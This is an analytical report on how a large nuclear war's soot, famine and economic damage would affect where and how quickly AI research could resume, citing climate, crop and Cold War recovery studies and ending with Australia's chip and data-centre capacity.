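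## Nuclear winter after a 2,000-warhead war

Nuclear winter is years of cold and darkness caused by soot from burning cities. It could ruin harvests in countries that no warhead or electromagnetic pulse would reach, so it matters even for a bystander state with undamaged data centres and a working grid. Climate modellers largely agree on what a given amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would do, but disagree about how much would get there.

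### From burning cities to a darkened sky

The heat and shock wave of a nuclear explosion both start fires in a city, though the shock wave can also blow some out. According to the National Academies, if there is enough fuel and the weather allows, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a strong column of hot air rising above it. Where there is less to burn, the wind may instead drive a line of flames across the ground.

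How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 17 kilometres up, is above the rain and can stay there for years.

Sunlight can lift soot higher still, because the black particles absorb it and warm the surrounding air, which rises and carries them along. Smoke from a Canadian forest fire in August 2017 climbed from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within a few weeks, according to Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*. That fire put only a few tenths of a teragram (Tg, a million tonnes) of smoke into the stratosphere.

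### Ten years of dim sunlight

Coupe and colleagues simulated the climate after a war in which the United States and Russia explode 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each over urban areas. They took the amount of soot from an earlier estimate rather than simulating the fires. They rounded that estimate down from 180 Tg to 150 Tg and, in the model, released the soot high over the two countries during one week in May.

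In the simulation, soot covers most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and reaches the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks. Some of it rises to about 80 kilometres. For the first six months, the ground receives 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight. The light stays below 40 percent for three years and takes about ten years to return to normal.

One year after the war, the average global temperature is 9.5 °C below normal, and much of the Northern Hemisphere stays below freezing in summer. During the last ice age, the global average was about 5 °C lower than today. The lowest temperatures come two years after the war because the oceans lose their heat slowly. In the sixth year, the world is still about 6 °C colder than normal. Even after sunlight returns, cold oceans and extra sea ice keep the world 0.5 to 1 °C below normal until about the fifteenth year.

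An older model produced similar cooling in 2007 but a slower recovery. Its soot particles stayed the same size, whereas those in the newer model stick together, grow heavier and fall. The newer model loses about 63 percent of its soot in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in the older one. After ten years, less than 2 Tg of soot remains in the newer model and 19 Tg in the older. Nobody else had run a comprehensive simulation of a war this size by 2019, so the ten-year figure comes from very few runs.

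The returning sunlight could be harmful, because hot soot in the stratosphere destroys ozone. In the simulations used by Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, 150 Tg of soot destroys up to about three quarters of the world's ozone. The soot blocks ultraviolet light at first, but as it thins, the ultraviolet index in the tropics rises above 35 and stays there from about the sixth to the tenth year. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Xu and colleagues expect slightly fewer skin cancer deaths overall because of the dark early years, but nobody has yet worked out the damage to crops. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports a study that found about as much ozone damage from a war between India and Pakistan as from a larger one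 between the United States and Russia.

### The estimate of five billion deaths

The best-known famine estimate, from 2022, is that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. An international team led from Rutgers University fed climate simulations into models of crops and sea fisheries, then estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the team assumed that other crops would have the same average loss.

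With 150 Tg of soot, the temperature over cropland would fall by up to 14.8 °C, and the four crops would provide about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war. Fishing could not make up the difference, since wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories. Even 5 Tg of soot would reduce crop calories by 7 percent, more than any drop since records began in 1961.

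The death toll counts the people whom their own country could not feed. The team assumed that food trade stops completely, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that each country then gives half of its animal feed to people. The team also assumed that each country shares its food to save as many people as possible, so some receive 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest receive nothing. On these assumptions, 5.34 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study have no food by the end of the second year. If households wasted nothing, the number would fall to 5.08 billion.

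No government would ration that efficiently, so more people could die than estimated. The estimate also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and damage from ultraviolet light. But it assumes that farmers don't switch crops or build greenhouses, that countries don't trade food, and that no food is made in factories. It also uses the 2010 population without subtracting the people killed in the explosions. The estimate is best read as what could happen if people adapted very little.

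The team also modelled smaller amounts of soot. The table shows the food available in the second year as a percentage of the 2010 level, with no trade and half of all animal feed going to people.

| Country | 16 Tg | 27 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 67 | 21 | 1 |
| China | 59 | 40 | 19 | Less than 1 |
| Russia | 44 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 88 | 73 | 28 | 6 |
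| France | 133 | 128 | 111 | 1 |
| India | 100 | 103 | 82 | 35 |
| World | 94 | 83 | 63 | 23 |

France has more food than before in three of the four cases because it keeps the grain it would have exported or fed to animals. Russia and China lose more because much of their farmland is already almost too cold for crops. India's farmland is warmer and can cool more before crops fail. Australia and New Zealand would be among the least affected countries. These figures cover only the effects of soot and the loss of trade, so a country under attack would do worse.

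More than four fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, which would both lose most of their food at 47 Tg of soot. The chipmaking countries Japan and Taiwan each grow less than 40 percent of the calories they eat, so they would go hungry if trade stopped, even without a nuclear winter.

### How much soot would 2,000 warheads make?

The 150 Tg case involves a much larger attack on cities than the National Academies' 2,000-warhead scenario, in which only 400 warheads explode in or next to urban areas. In the famine study, 4,400 warheads hit urban targets, with five times the total explosive energy.

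The 2,000-warhead war would produce about 30 Tg of soot if soot increases in proportion to the explosive energy used on cities, or about 14 Tg if it increases with the number of warheads used on them. Both estimates could be too low, because an attacker's first few hundred warheads would probably hit the places with the most to burn. In one of the study's India-Pakistan scenarios, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons each produce 47 Tg. A range of 15 to 50 Tg therefore seems reasonable for the 2,000-warhead war, provided that soot forms and rises as these modellers expect. The 400-warhead war between the United States and China might produce about as much, since nearly the same explosive energy would hit urban areas.

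The famine study's cases between 16 and 47 Tg leave 0.9 to 2.5 billion people without food. That would be by far the worst famine in history, but unlike in the 150 Tg case, several countries could still feed themselves, which is an important difference for AI.

### The dispute over fires

The main challenge to these estimates comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) models a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. Earlier researchers had assumed that such a war would put 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. When the Los Alamos team started its climate model with that amount, it got about the same cooling.

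The team then simulated the fires, which produced about 3.7 Tg of soot. The vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. The cooling was much weaker and statistically significant only in the first five years. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also traces the disagreement to the amount of soot and the kind of fire.

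Alan Robock, Brian Toon and other researchers behind the earlier estimates objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, simulated only 40 minutes of the fire, and used dry air. In a real plume, water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher.

The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), having run new simulations with a range of fuel loads. It said that its simulated wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes early in a fire. It agreed that condensation needed more research and that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense, mostly concrete cities of India and Pakistan.

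Later simulations of firestorm plumes supported Robock's side, finding that condensation provides much of the lift. The researchers concluded that dry simulations should not be used to estimate how high the smoke rises, which seriously weakens the 12-kilometre result. The argument about concrete is harder to dismiss, because a city that burns poorly makes less soot and a weaker plume. Reisner told Derouin (2019), in *Nuclear winter may bring a decade of destruction*, that the big question is how much fuel there is.

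The Los Alamos result applies to 15-kiloton weapons used on South Asian cities. American and Russian warheads are many times more powerful and would set fire to much larger areas, and many American suburbs consist of wooden houses. A full strategic exchange could therefore produce firestorms even if the smaller war did not.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that nuclear winter would discredit, and complains that they do not work with their civilian colleagues. These are good reasons to check the weapons laboratories' work closely, but they are not evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross also accepts that neither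 side has been politically neutral.

The National Academies committee did not take a side. It considers the science of the climate's response relatively robust, but has much less confidence in predictions of how a war would be fought, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The city fires of the 1940s may be poor guides because modern cities differ so much in materials and fire safety. Another major unknown is how much soot would be washed out by rain. The committee wants separate teams to run their models on the same inputs to find where the results diverge.

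Work in 2026 has not closed the gap. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for an October lecture by Toon, says that deaths from the explosions are fairly easy to calculate and could reach the hundreds of millions. It adds that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people, but that those deaths are difficult to predict. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, collects papers from a June workshop in Stockholm on the science and what governments should do about it. Ross expects the United Nations' scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war to publish its findings in 2027, which will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

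### What could reduce the famine

Stored food would delay starvation. Countries usually hold cereal stocks equal to roughly 30 percent of a year's use, which would last about four months at the normal rate, and longer if none went to animals. The famine study includes these stocks in the first year only. Strict rationing from the first week could leave some for the second year, when the shortage would be much worse.

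Changing how food is used and shared would do more. If people ate all the crops they now feed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot, though not with 150 Tg. So a famine after the 2,000-warhead war would be mainly a failure of trade and distribution, at least while farmers still had fuel and fertiliser.

Hardier crops would help with the cold but not with the lack of sunlight. Frosts of −2 to −4 °C can damage cereals that are in ear, but young winter wheat survives down to between −10 and −15 °C. Farmers would need to have enough seed in advance. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, calculated that if a war put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, New Zealand's present output of frost-resistant crops would fall 71 percent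 short of feeding its people. Even without a nuclear winter, the shortfall would be 26 percent.

Factories could also make food without sunlight. Some bacteria grow on methane or hydrogen and are rich in protein, and chemical plants can turn wood and straw into sugar. Mushrooms and seaweed need little or no light. The famine team left all of these out of its calculations and doubted that people could make such changes by the second year. The technology exists, but few factories are large enough to feed a country, and building more would take many of the same engineers, pumps and control systems that the power grid would need.

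### Food, power and AI research

The government of a country short of food would find it hard to justify training AI models with electricity that could be used to make food. Suppose a factory could turn a quarter (an illustrative figure) of its electricity into edible energy by growing bacteria on hydrogen. The 100 megawatts that a large AI site uses could then supply about 270,000 people with 1,911 kilocalories a day, although nobody could live on bacteria alone.

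Natural gas could also be used to make fertiliser, which needs no new technology. Most nitrogen fertiliser starts as ammonia, which factories make from natural gas. Turbines that supply 100 megawatts burn enough gas to make about 500 tonnes of ammonia a day. A year of that output would provide nitrogen for well over a million hectares at ordinary application rates. A country with an ammonia plant would probably send gas there before using it for power, except where crops would fail in the cold anyway.

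Running an existing model would be much easier to justify. A 10-kilowatt server uses the electricity needed to feed about 27 people in the same way, but a good model could help plan rations, advise farmers on unfamiliar crops and design food factories. Governments might want a few hundred such servers even in the worst years.

Engineers, like electricity, would be scarce. Those who run data centres understand power supplies, cooling and control systems, and the same skills would be needed in food factories and at damaged substations. Researchers could be spared more easily, but they would still need to be fed. Countries would import grain, diesel and spare parts before AI chips. Chipmaking countries might be an exception. If Taiwan or South Korea survived but could not feed itself, it would have a strong reason to keep its fabs open and trade chips for grain, though buyers would mostly want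 ordinary chips for tractors and power stations.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices and overwhelm governments far from any explosion. A country outside the war with enough food might still have to deal with refugees and a financial crisis before it could turn to research.

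Famine does not always stop a government's research, however. The Soviet Union continued its atomic bomb project through the famine of 1946 and 1947. A state that expected to win the war with advanced AI, or to prevent the next one, might feed its researchers and let others starve. But the Soviet Union still had most of its harvest, and a government that lost 99 percent of its food could not keep its researchers fed for long.

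The table gives rough judgements of how long food shortages alone would rule out a large training run. It leaves out damage to chips and power supplies.

| Soot | Country that loses most of its food | Country that can still feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Tg | 20 years or more | 5 to 10 years |
| 15 to 50 Tg | 5 to 10 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Very little | 1 to 3 years, through lost trade | Less than a year |

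The first figure is longer than the ten years of dim light because most countries would lose more than three quarters of their people by the end of the second year. The survivors would have to rebuild farming, government and schools before they could spare anyone to work on AI. In a country that could still feed itself, the delay would come mostly from fuel shortages, the loss of trade and the need to help its neighbours.

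If a 2,000-warhead war produced very little soot, farmers in Brazil or India would have a nearly normal growing season. Their problem would be getting diesel and fertiliser, and importers such as Japan would need ships and something to trade for grain. Food shortages would probably delay AI work in those countries for less time than it takes to replace a large power transformer or build a chip factory.

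## How fast economies and research recover: Cold War studies and the evidence after 1945

A country that survived the explosions and the famine would still need an economy that could fund AI research and supply it with machines. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), in *Global Nuclear Effects*, count more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war from the 1950s to the 1980s. Most concluded that the economy would eventually recover. Nobody has since studied the effects on an economy that depends on computers and foreign suppliers as extensively. The recovery of cities and universities bombed in the Second World War is better evidence than the models, although that war did less damage than a nuclear war would.

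### What Cold War planners predicted

The best-known optimist was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mostly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn argued that disasters "come in very different sizes" (quoted by the Hoover Institution). He estimated in a table that the economy would need one year to recover if 2 million Americans died, ten years for 20 million, fifty for 80 million and a hundred for 160 million.

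Kahn had directed a RAND study of recovery in 1958. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987) describes the study's economic model, in which Paul Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons completely destroyed the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, which had a third of the country's population and more than half of its manufacturing. That is about 17 times the total yield that hits urban areas in the National Academies' 2,000-warhead scenario.

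Clark divided the economy into nine sectors and assumed that each could produce in proportion to the factories it had left. After one year, output would be 56 percent of its pre-war level, which per person was about as much as Americans had produced in 1940. After ten years, output would be 89 percent of the pre-war level if the country invested at a constant rate, and 128 percent if people accepted five years without a rise in consumption. Reaching 128 percent would require growth of nearly 10 percent a year for nine years. Japan later came close to that rate, but it had American help and foreign customers.

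Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked a more basic question: could the surviving economy keep itself going at all? Winter considered a range of attacks and did not predict a recovery time. The central condition is

*L* *f*(*K*/*L*) = *cL* + *dK* + *R*.

Here *L* is the number of surviving workers and *K* is the stock of buildings and machines. The function *f* gives output per worker, which rises with *K* per worker. On the right, *c* is what a worker's household needs to live, *d* is the share of *K* that wears out each year, and *R* is unavoidable government spending. The equation gives the smallest *K* at which the economy can sustain itself. An economy with less than this shrinks, unless people can live on stored food long enough to rebuild.

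Winter called this a race between rebuilding and running out of stocks. If output covers 80 percent of a year's needs and people put the equivalent of another 10 percent into new equipment, they use up 30 percent of a year's needs from storage every year, so a six-month reserve lasts 20 months. Winter warned that such calculations would probably be too optimistic, because the surviving mix of factories and workers would not match what the survivors needed.

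Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was much less confident about recovery. Its report *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) considers attacks of several sizes. A strike on missile silos and bases alone would at worst slightly impair the economy's capacity for growth, though replacing the people killed would take decades. A strike by ten missiles on oil refineries would destroy about two thirds of the country's refining capacity. Restoring the fuel supply would take years, partly because many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries would be dead.

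*The Effects of Nuclear War* gives no recovery time for an attack on the full range of military and economic targets. It says that even a few million people could run a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions, and that the ruins would probably provide enough equipment and raw materials. It treats organisation as the bigger problem, because people would not leave home to work if looters might come, work for money that nobody trusted, or repair a factory that somebody else might own. If the country used up its stocks before production recovered, it might return to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. These judgements assume no significant ecological damage, so a nuclear winter would make recovery harder still.

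Later studies predicted a slower recovery. A 1982 Cato Institute report argued that earlier researchers had greatly understated the damage to society. Stoutland and colleagues quote its estimate that recovery would take 40 or 50 years, if it was possible at all. The economists Dresch and Baum had calculated in 1973 that output would return to 80 percent of its pre-war level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack.

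In *Nuclear Crash* (1987), Sastry, Romm and Tsipis used a newer model, commissioned by the US government, to look for the smallest attack that would ruin the US economy. They found that 1 or 2 percent of the Soviet arsenal might be enough if it destroyed the supply of liquid fuel. Transport would fail, most of the population could starve within months, and the survivors might live at near-medieval levels for decades. They advise readers to trust the general trend in these results but not the exact numbers. Adjusted for the area each warhead damages, the attack is about as large as the urban part of the National Academies' US–China scenario, though China would suffer some of the damage in that war.

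| Study | Attack on the United States | Main assumption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, for Kahn (1958) | 1,500 Mt on 50 metropolitan areas | Surviving factories keep working | 89 to 128 percent of pre-war output after ten years |
| Winter (1963) | A range of attacks | Only physical limits matter | No date |
| Dresch and Baum (1973) | 500 Mt | Markets and institutions work | 80 percent of pre-war output within nine years |
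| Office of Technology Assessment (1979) | A large attack on military and economic targets | No significant ecological damage | Unknown, with a possible fall to a medieval economy |
| Sastry and colleagues (1987) | About 240 warheads on fuel supplies | Shortages spread between sectors | None for decades |

### Why the models recover so fast

Michael Kennedy and Kevin Lewis took up this disagreement in "On Keeping Them Down; or, Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?", a chapter in Ball and Richelson's *Strategic Nuclear Targeting*. They criticise the modellers for taking for granted much of what a country would have to rebuild. The simulated economies still have working organisations and markets, and substitutes are available for whatever the war has destroyed.

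Hill makes a similar point in more detail. Most of the models assume a currency that people accept, property rights, courts, and firms and workers with a reason to produce. Any of these could be lost in a nuclear war, even in a region where every factory survived.

West Germany's experience suggests that institutions can matter as much as factories. In June 1948, the authorities introduced a new currency and lifted many price controls, and industrial output rose by about half within six months. That was too fast to come from rebuilding. Much of the capacity already existed, but before the reform firms had little reason to sell goods for money that was losing its value.

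The assumption about substitutes is just as important. In a 1965 study that Hill describes, Wright and Smith simulated an attack that left 82 percent of American industrial capacity standing. The economy produced nothing when they required every industry to have all its usual inputs, but when they let industries do without some inputs, 78 percent of the surviving capacity could operate, or about 64 percent of the pre-war total.

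Most industries fall between these extremes, but chipmaking is unusually close to the first. A builder who runs out of bricks can use timber, but a fab that changes its photoresist may need months of tests before it makes good chips again. A study of the aluminium industry found that some inputs cost very little but had no suitable replacement. The same would be true of many of the chemicals used in a fab. Economic models tend to understate the importance of such inputs because they measure it by price.

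Combining different products into one sector can hide a shortage. In 1960, Clark and another RAND economist, Donald Bear, simulated the loss of 80 cities. Scientific instruments had the worst shortage, with demand nearly twice supply, while radio and television equipment had one of the largest surpluses. A similar model today might show a surplus of electronics because people had stopped buying phones, even if nobody could make an AI processor.

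A country's total output could recover in ten or fifteen years without advanced chipmaking returning, because much of the early growth would come from farming, housing and simple goods. If the country could import everything a chip factory needs, building one would probably take about three to five years, as in peacetime, once it had money and reliable power. If it had to replace the foreign toolmakers and chemical companies, twenty to thirty years seems a more reasonable guess.

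Most of the Cold War studies also ignored the rest of the world. Hill considered the international economy the most neglected topic in the field. Many countries would probably escape direct damage, and these are the most likely to resume AI work. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) reports an estimate that a US–Russia war would destroy about 3 percent of the world's industrial capacity but reduce industrial output by 24 percent. Jehn and two colleagues based the estimate on past disasters, from hurricanes to the Second World War. If output then grew by 3 percent a year, it would take about nine years to return to its old level. The estimate extends the historical pattern to a much larger disaster and covers only the damage from the explosions.

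### How bombed cities recovered

Optimism about recovery has always relied heavily on history. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of hardship after a nuclear war but concluded that the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Economists have since tested parts of that record.

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied whether the American bombing of Japan permanently changed the relative size of its cities. The bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. For 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings to estimate how much of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 was due to bombing. They then checked whether the cities that had lost the most grew faster between 1947 and 1960.

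The main result is a coefficient linking the two periods, which would be 0 if the losses were permanent and −1 if cities made up for them completely. The estimate was close to −1, so a typical city regained its old place among Japan's cities within about 15 years. Davis and Weinstein later found that bombed cities had usually regained their former industries too. Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations in about ten years, according to Jehn, though Hiroshima took until about 1975 to catch up with its earlier growth trend.

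These findings suggest that AI companies might return to the San Francisco Bay Area even after its destruction, if the United States were still a functioning country. They are much weaker evidence about how soon the companies would return. Davis and Weinstein compared Japanese cities with one another, so their result would be the same whether Japan as a whole recovered quickly or slowly. Also, most of the people who had left the Japanese cities were still alive and could move back.

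### Lost scientists and lost buildings

For research, the most relevant evidence comes from German and Austrian universities. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of two disasters on their science departments. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Both the dismissals and the bombing affected some departments severely and others not at all, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

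Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and this loss persisted in the long run. The effect of losing 10 percent of its buildings was temporary and smaller, at only 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another. If output follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations moves a department from the middle of the ranking to the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 moves it to the 48th.

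Dismissing star scientists did much more harm, because they had attracted other good scientists to the department. In related work that Clarivate summarises, Waldinger found no clear loss of output among established scholars who kept their posts when colleagues were dismissed, but younger mathematicians did suffer. Much of the lasting damage therefore seems to have come through hiring and teaching. In the more heavily bombed German cities, children who were of school age during the war also ended up with about 0.4 fewer years of education on average.

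The finding about people probably applies to AI, but the finding about buildings may not apply to chips. Scientists in the 1930s needed far less equipment than AI researchers do, and after the war universities could order replacements from industries that still existed. A large cluster of AI chips would be much harder to replace than a laboratory if nobody was making new chips.

The dismissals also harmed Germany more than science, because many of the scientists emigrated and continued their research in Britain or the United States. A nuclear war would kill researchers, and every country would lose their knowledge. Survivors might still move to a bystander state, and Waldinger's result suggests that a few famous ones could attract many others.

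Japan, West Germany and their universities recovered while the world's largest economy was undamaged. At the end of the war, the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. It gave about $13 billion to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan and also supported Japan. Access to American machines, food and customers may have mattered more than the money. After a strategic nuclear exchange, the United States would need such help itself. Europe, India or Brazil might offer some, but none of them could supply a full set of chipmaking tools.

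### Where AI researchers live, and whether AI could replace them

MacroPolo, a research group, studied people who had papers at a leading AI conference. It found that about 42 percent of the top fifth worked in the United States in 2022 and 28 percent in China. Among the top 2 percent, the figures were 57 and 12 percent. About 30 percent of each group worked elsewhere. Within the top 2 percent, Britain had the largest share of those working elsewhere, so a war that also involved NATO would put many of them in danger too.

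If a war killed half of the leading researchers in both the United States and China, the world would lose about 35 percent of its leading researchers. By comparison, German physics, chemistry and mathematics lost a fifth or less of their scientists in the Nazi dismissals. A war confined to missile silos and military bases would kill a much smaller share of the two countries' researchers, while attacks on cities could kill more than half.

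Conference papers are also a poor guide to who can manage a frontier training run. Nobody has published a count of the people with that unwritten knowledge. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers and engineers, but perhaps only a few hundred at each have worked closely on the largest runs. A reasonable guess is one to three thousand people worldwide, a third of whom could live in a single city.

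Knowledge of how to build language models may be easier to regain than knowledge of how to make chips. The methods behind today's models are less than ten years old, so even the experts learned them recently. Chinese companies have built strong models without their American rivals' private code, using published papers and their own experiments. A group of good programmers could probably relearn most of what it needed to know in three to seven years, if it had enough chips to practise on. A group with only 5,000 chips would not need to know how to keep 100,000 working together.

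The German departments also had no machines that could do part of a missing scientist's work. A country with a strong open-weight model could use it to write code, run experiments and teach newcomers. Teaching may be especially valuable, because much of the damage in Germany fell on younger scientists. A surviving project with 10,000 good chips could use a tenth of them, enough for 125 eight-chip servers, to run AI assistants. If each server can run 50 assistants at once, the project would have about 6,000 assistants and still have 9,000 chips for experiments.

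But 6,000 assistants are not equivalent to 6,000 experienced researchers. People can use an AI system to learn a published method, but perhaps not to find out why a company abandoned an idea after a failed run that nobody wrote about. The companies' own code and records would help, especially now that AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, but an attack that killed the staff could also destroy those files.

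AI could replace many junior researchers but fewer of the people who decide what to try. For a bystander state with plenty of chips and a few dozen experienced people, the loss of researchers elsewhere might delay its work by two to five years. With no experienced people, a delay of five to ten years seems more likely. The delay would be shorter if AI could already run research projects on its own when the war began. A chip shortage would delay most bystanders for longer than the loss of researchers would.

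### After a complete collapse

These estimates apply to countries that still have a government, schools and some industry. If every such country collapsed, recovery would take centuries or millennia. Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that even a collapse that killed most of humanity would be unlikely to lead directly to extinction.

One rough estimate, based on archaeology and historical records, is that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. It allows around 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise. The estimate assumes favourable conditions, including a stable climate, and its author is much less sure that industrialisation would happen a second time.

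Even a very destructive nuclear war would be unlikely to send everyone back to hunting and gathering, because survivors would have domesticated crops, books and scrap metal. The last 500 years of the estimate are a better guide to recovery from the medieval economy that *The Effects of Nuclear War* warned about. China has shown that industrialization can go much faster. It cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in some 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed.

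A ruined country could follow the same path if an industrial country was willing to trade with it. If no industrial country was left, the survivors would have to work from books and salvaged machines, and the most accessible coal and metal ores would already have been mined. Copies of AI models would be of little use to them, because most hard drives and memory chips would fail within decades, long before anyone could build a computer to read them.

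## Australia as a place to resume AI work, compared with other countries

After a nuclear war, AI work would have the best chance of resuming in a country that kept its government, its harvest and its power stations. Researchers who study global catastrophes name Australia as such a country more often than any other. It is far from the likely battlefields and grows much more food than its people eat. Since August 2026 it has also had an AI data centre big enough to train a serious model. But it imports most of its fuel and has no factory that can make advanced chips.

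### Why researchers pick Australia

Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on how different regions would cope with global catastrophes. They selected 75 from the 3,200 records found in a database search, and experts on the team added 77 that the search had missed. They counted how often each country came up as resilient, either because a document named it or because it fitted the factors a document described. Australia came up most often. It was also the only country that documents directly named as resilient to all three groups of catastrophe reviewed: loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure and pandemics.

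In a study published in 2022, New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson estimated how many calories per person each of 38 island countries could produce in a nuclear winter, by subtracting the losses predicted by crop models from the country's usual production. They excluded countries that fell below 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. With 150 Tg of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu remained. They then compared islands on 13 measures, including energy supply, manufacturing, political stability and military spending, and Australia came first. In an early version of the study, Australia's food production fell by only about a quarter and could have fed 85 million people in addition to its own population.

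These two results are not fully independent, because Boyd also co-wrote the 2026 review. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and that other countries may be just as resilient but have had less attention. Uruguay, for example, has many of the right characteristics. Jehn and colleagues describe their country results as illustrations, not as a ranking.

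Jehn and colleagues think that even Australia and New Zealand would struggle without imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser, and Boyd and Wilson expect any island cut off from trade to lose its industry gradually. Boyd and Wilson's ranking does not show this risk well because it averages a country's positions on the 13 measures. A huge food surplus can therefore offset weak manufacturing in the ranking, even though the country might still be unable to make parts for its tractors.

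### How New Zealand could fail with plenty of food

New Zealand came second in the ranking, and its food exports alone contain 3.9 times the energy its people eat. Much of the exported food is milk powder. Wilson and colleagues point out that dairy farming depends on trucks or trains to collect the milk every day and on large factories to process it. The trucks run on diesel, and New Zealand imports all its refined fuel because its only refinery closed in 2022. Once the diesel ran out, farmers would have to pour milk away while people in the cities went hungry.

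Spare parts would run out more slowly. New Zealand lacks the industry to make many of the parts its food factories need, according to the University of Otago (2023), where Wilson is a professor. A single broken valve could therefore stop a dairy factory that still had power, milk and staff. Boyd and Wilson add that companies often fly in foreign experts to repair essential machines, and that some major banks keep important data on servers overseas. They think enough failures of this kind could push the country back to 18th-century farming, without industry or computers.

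New Zealand's prospects seem better if its government acts early. The country gets most of its electricity from dams, and strict rationing could save diesel for farms and food deliveries while people adapted machines or grew crops for fuel. But The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* reports that Wilson has warned of "false security".

Australia has much more coal, gas and land than New Zealand, but it is not obviously better at making parts. It scores about five times as high on an index of manufactured exports that Boyd and Wilson used, but it also has about five times as many people.

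### Would Australia itself be a target?

Australia is a military ally of the United States and hosts intelligence stations that work with American forces. Boyd and Wilson mention that an enemy might try to disable one of them, Pine Gap in the central desert, with an electromagnetic pulse. New Zealand, which has been nuclear-free for decades, is probably safer in this respect.

A warhead that hit a remote base would do little harm to data centres in Sydney and Melbourne. An electromagnetic pulse over the centre of the continent could reach much further, and Australia would then face the same problems with relays, cooling systems and transformers as the countries that started the war.

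Russia would gain little from attacking Australia in a war with NATO. China would have more reason to, since Australia might already be fighting on the American side, but China also has fewer warheads to spare. A reasonable guess is that an enemy would use at least one nuclear weapon against Australia in about a third of US–China wars and a tenth of US–Russia wars, and would hit Sydney or Melbourne in well under half of those attacks.

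Australia's alliance with the United States has also helped it acquire a useful number of the best AI chips. The United States restricts sales of these chips to many countries but has let close allies buy them fairly freely.

### Chips and data centres

The largest known stock of AI chips in Australia is at a Melbourne site owned by Firmus, a company based in Australia and Singapore. Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that the site began operating in August with 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each has about as much computing power as two and a half H100s. The chips and the equipment around them use 41 megawatts.

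Two other projects would add many more chips. Firmus is building a larger site in Tasmania for about 36,800 GB300s and expects to finish it in late 2026, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. Sharon AI is installing up to 68,000 Nvidia chips, according to NVIDIA.

| Project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmus, Melbourne | 18,400 | 46,000 | Operating |
| Firmus, Tasmania | 36,800 | 92,000 | Due in late 2026 |
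| Sharon AI | Up to 68,000 | Up to 170,000 if they are GB300s | In progress |

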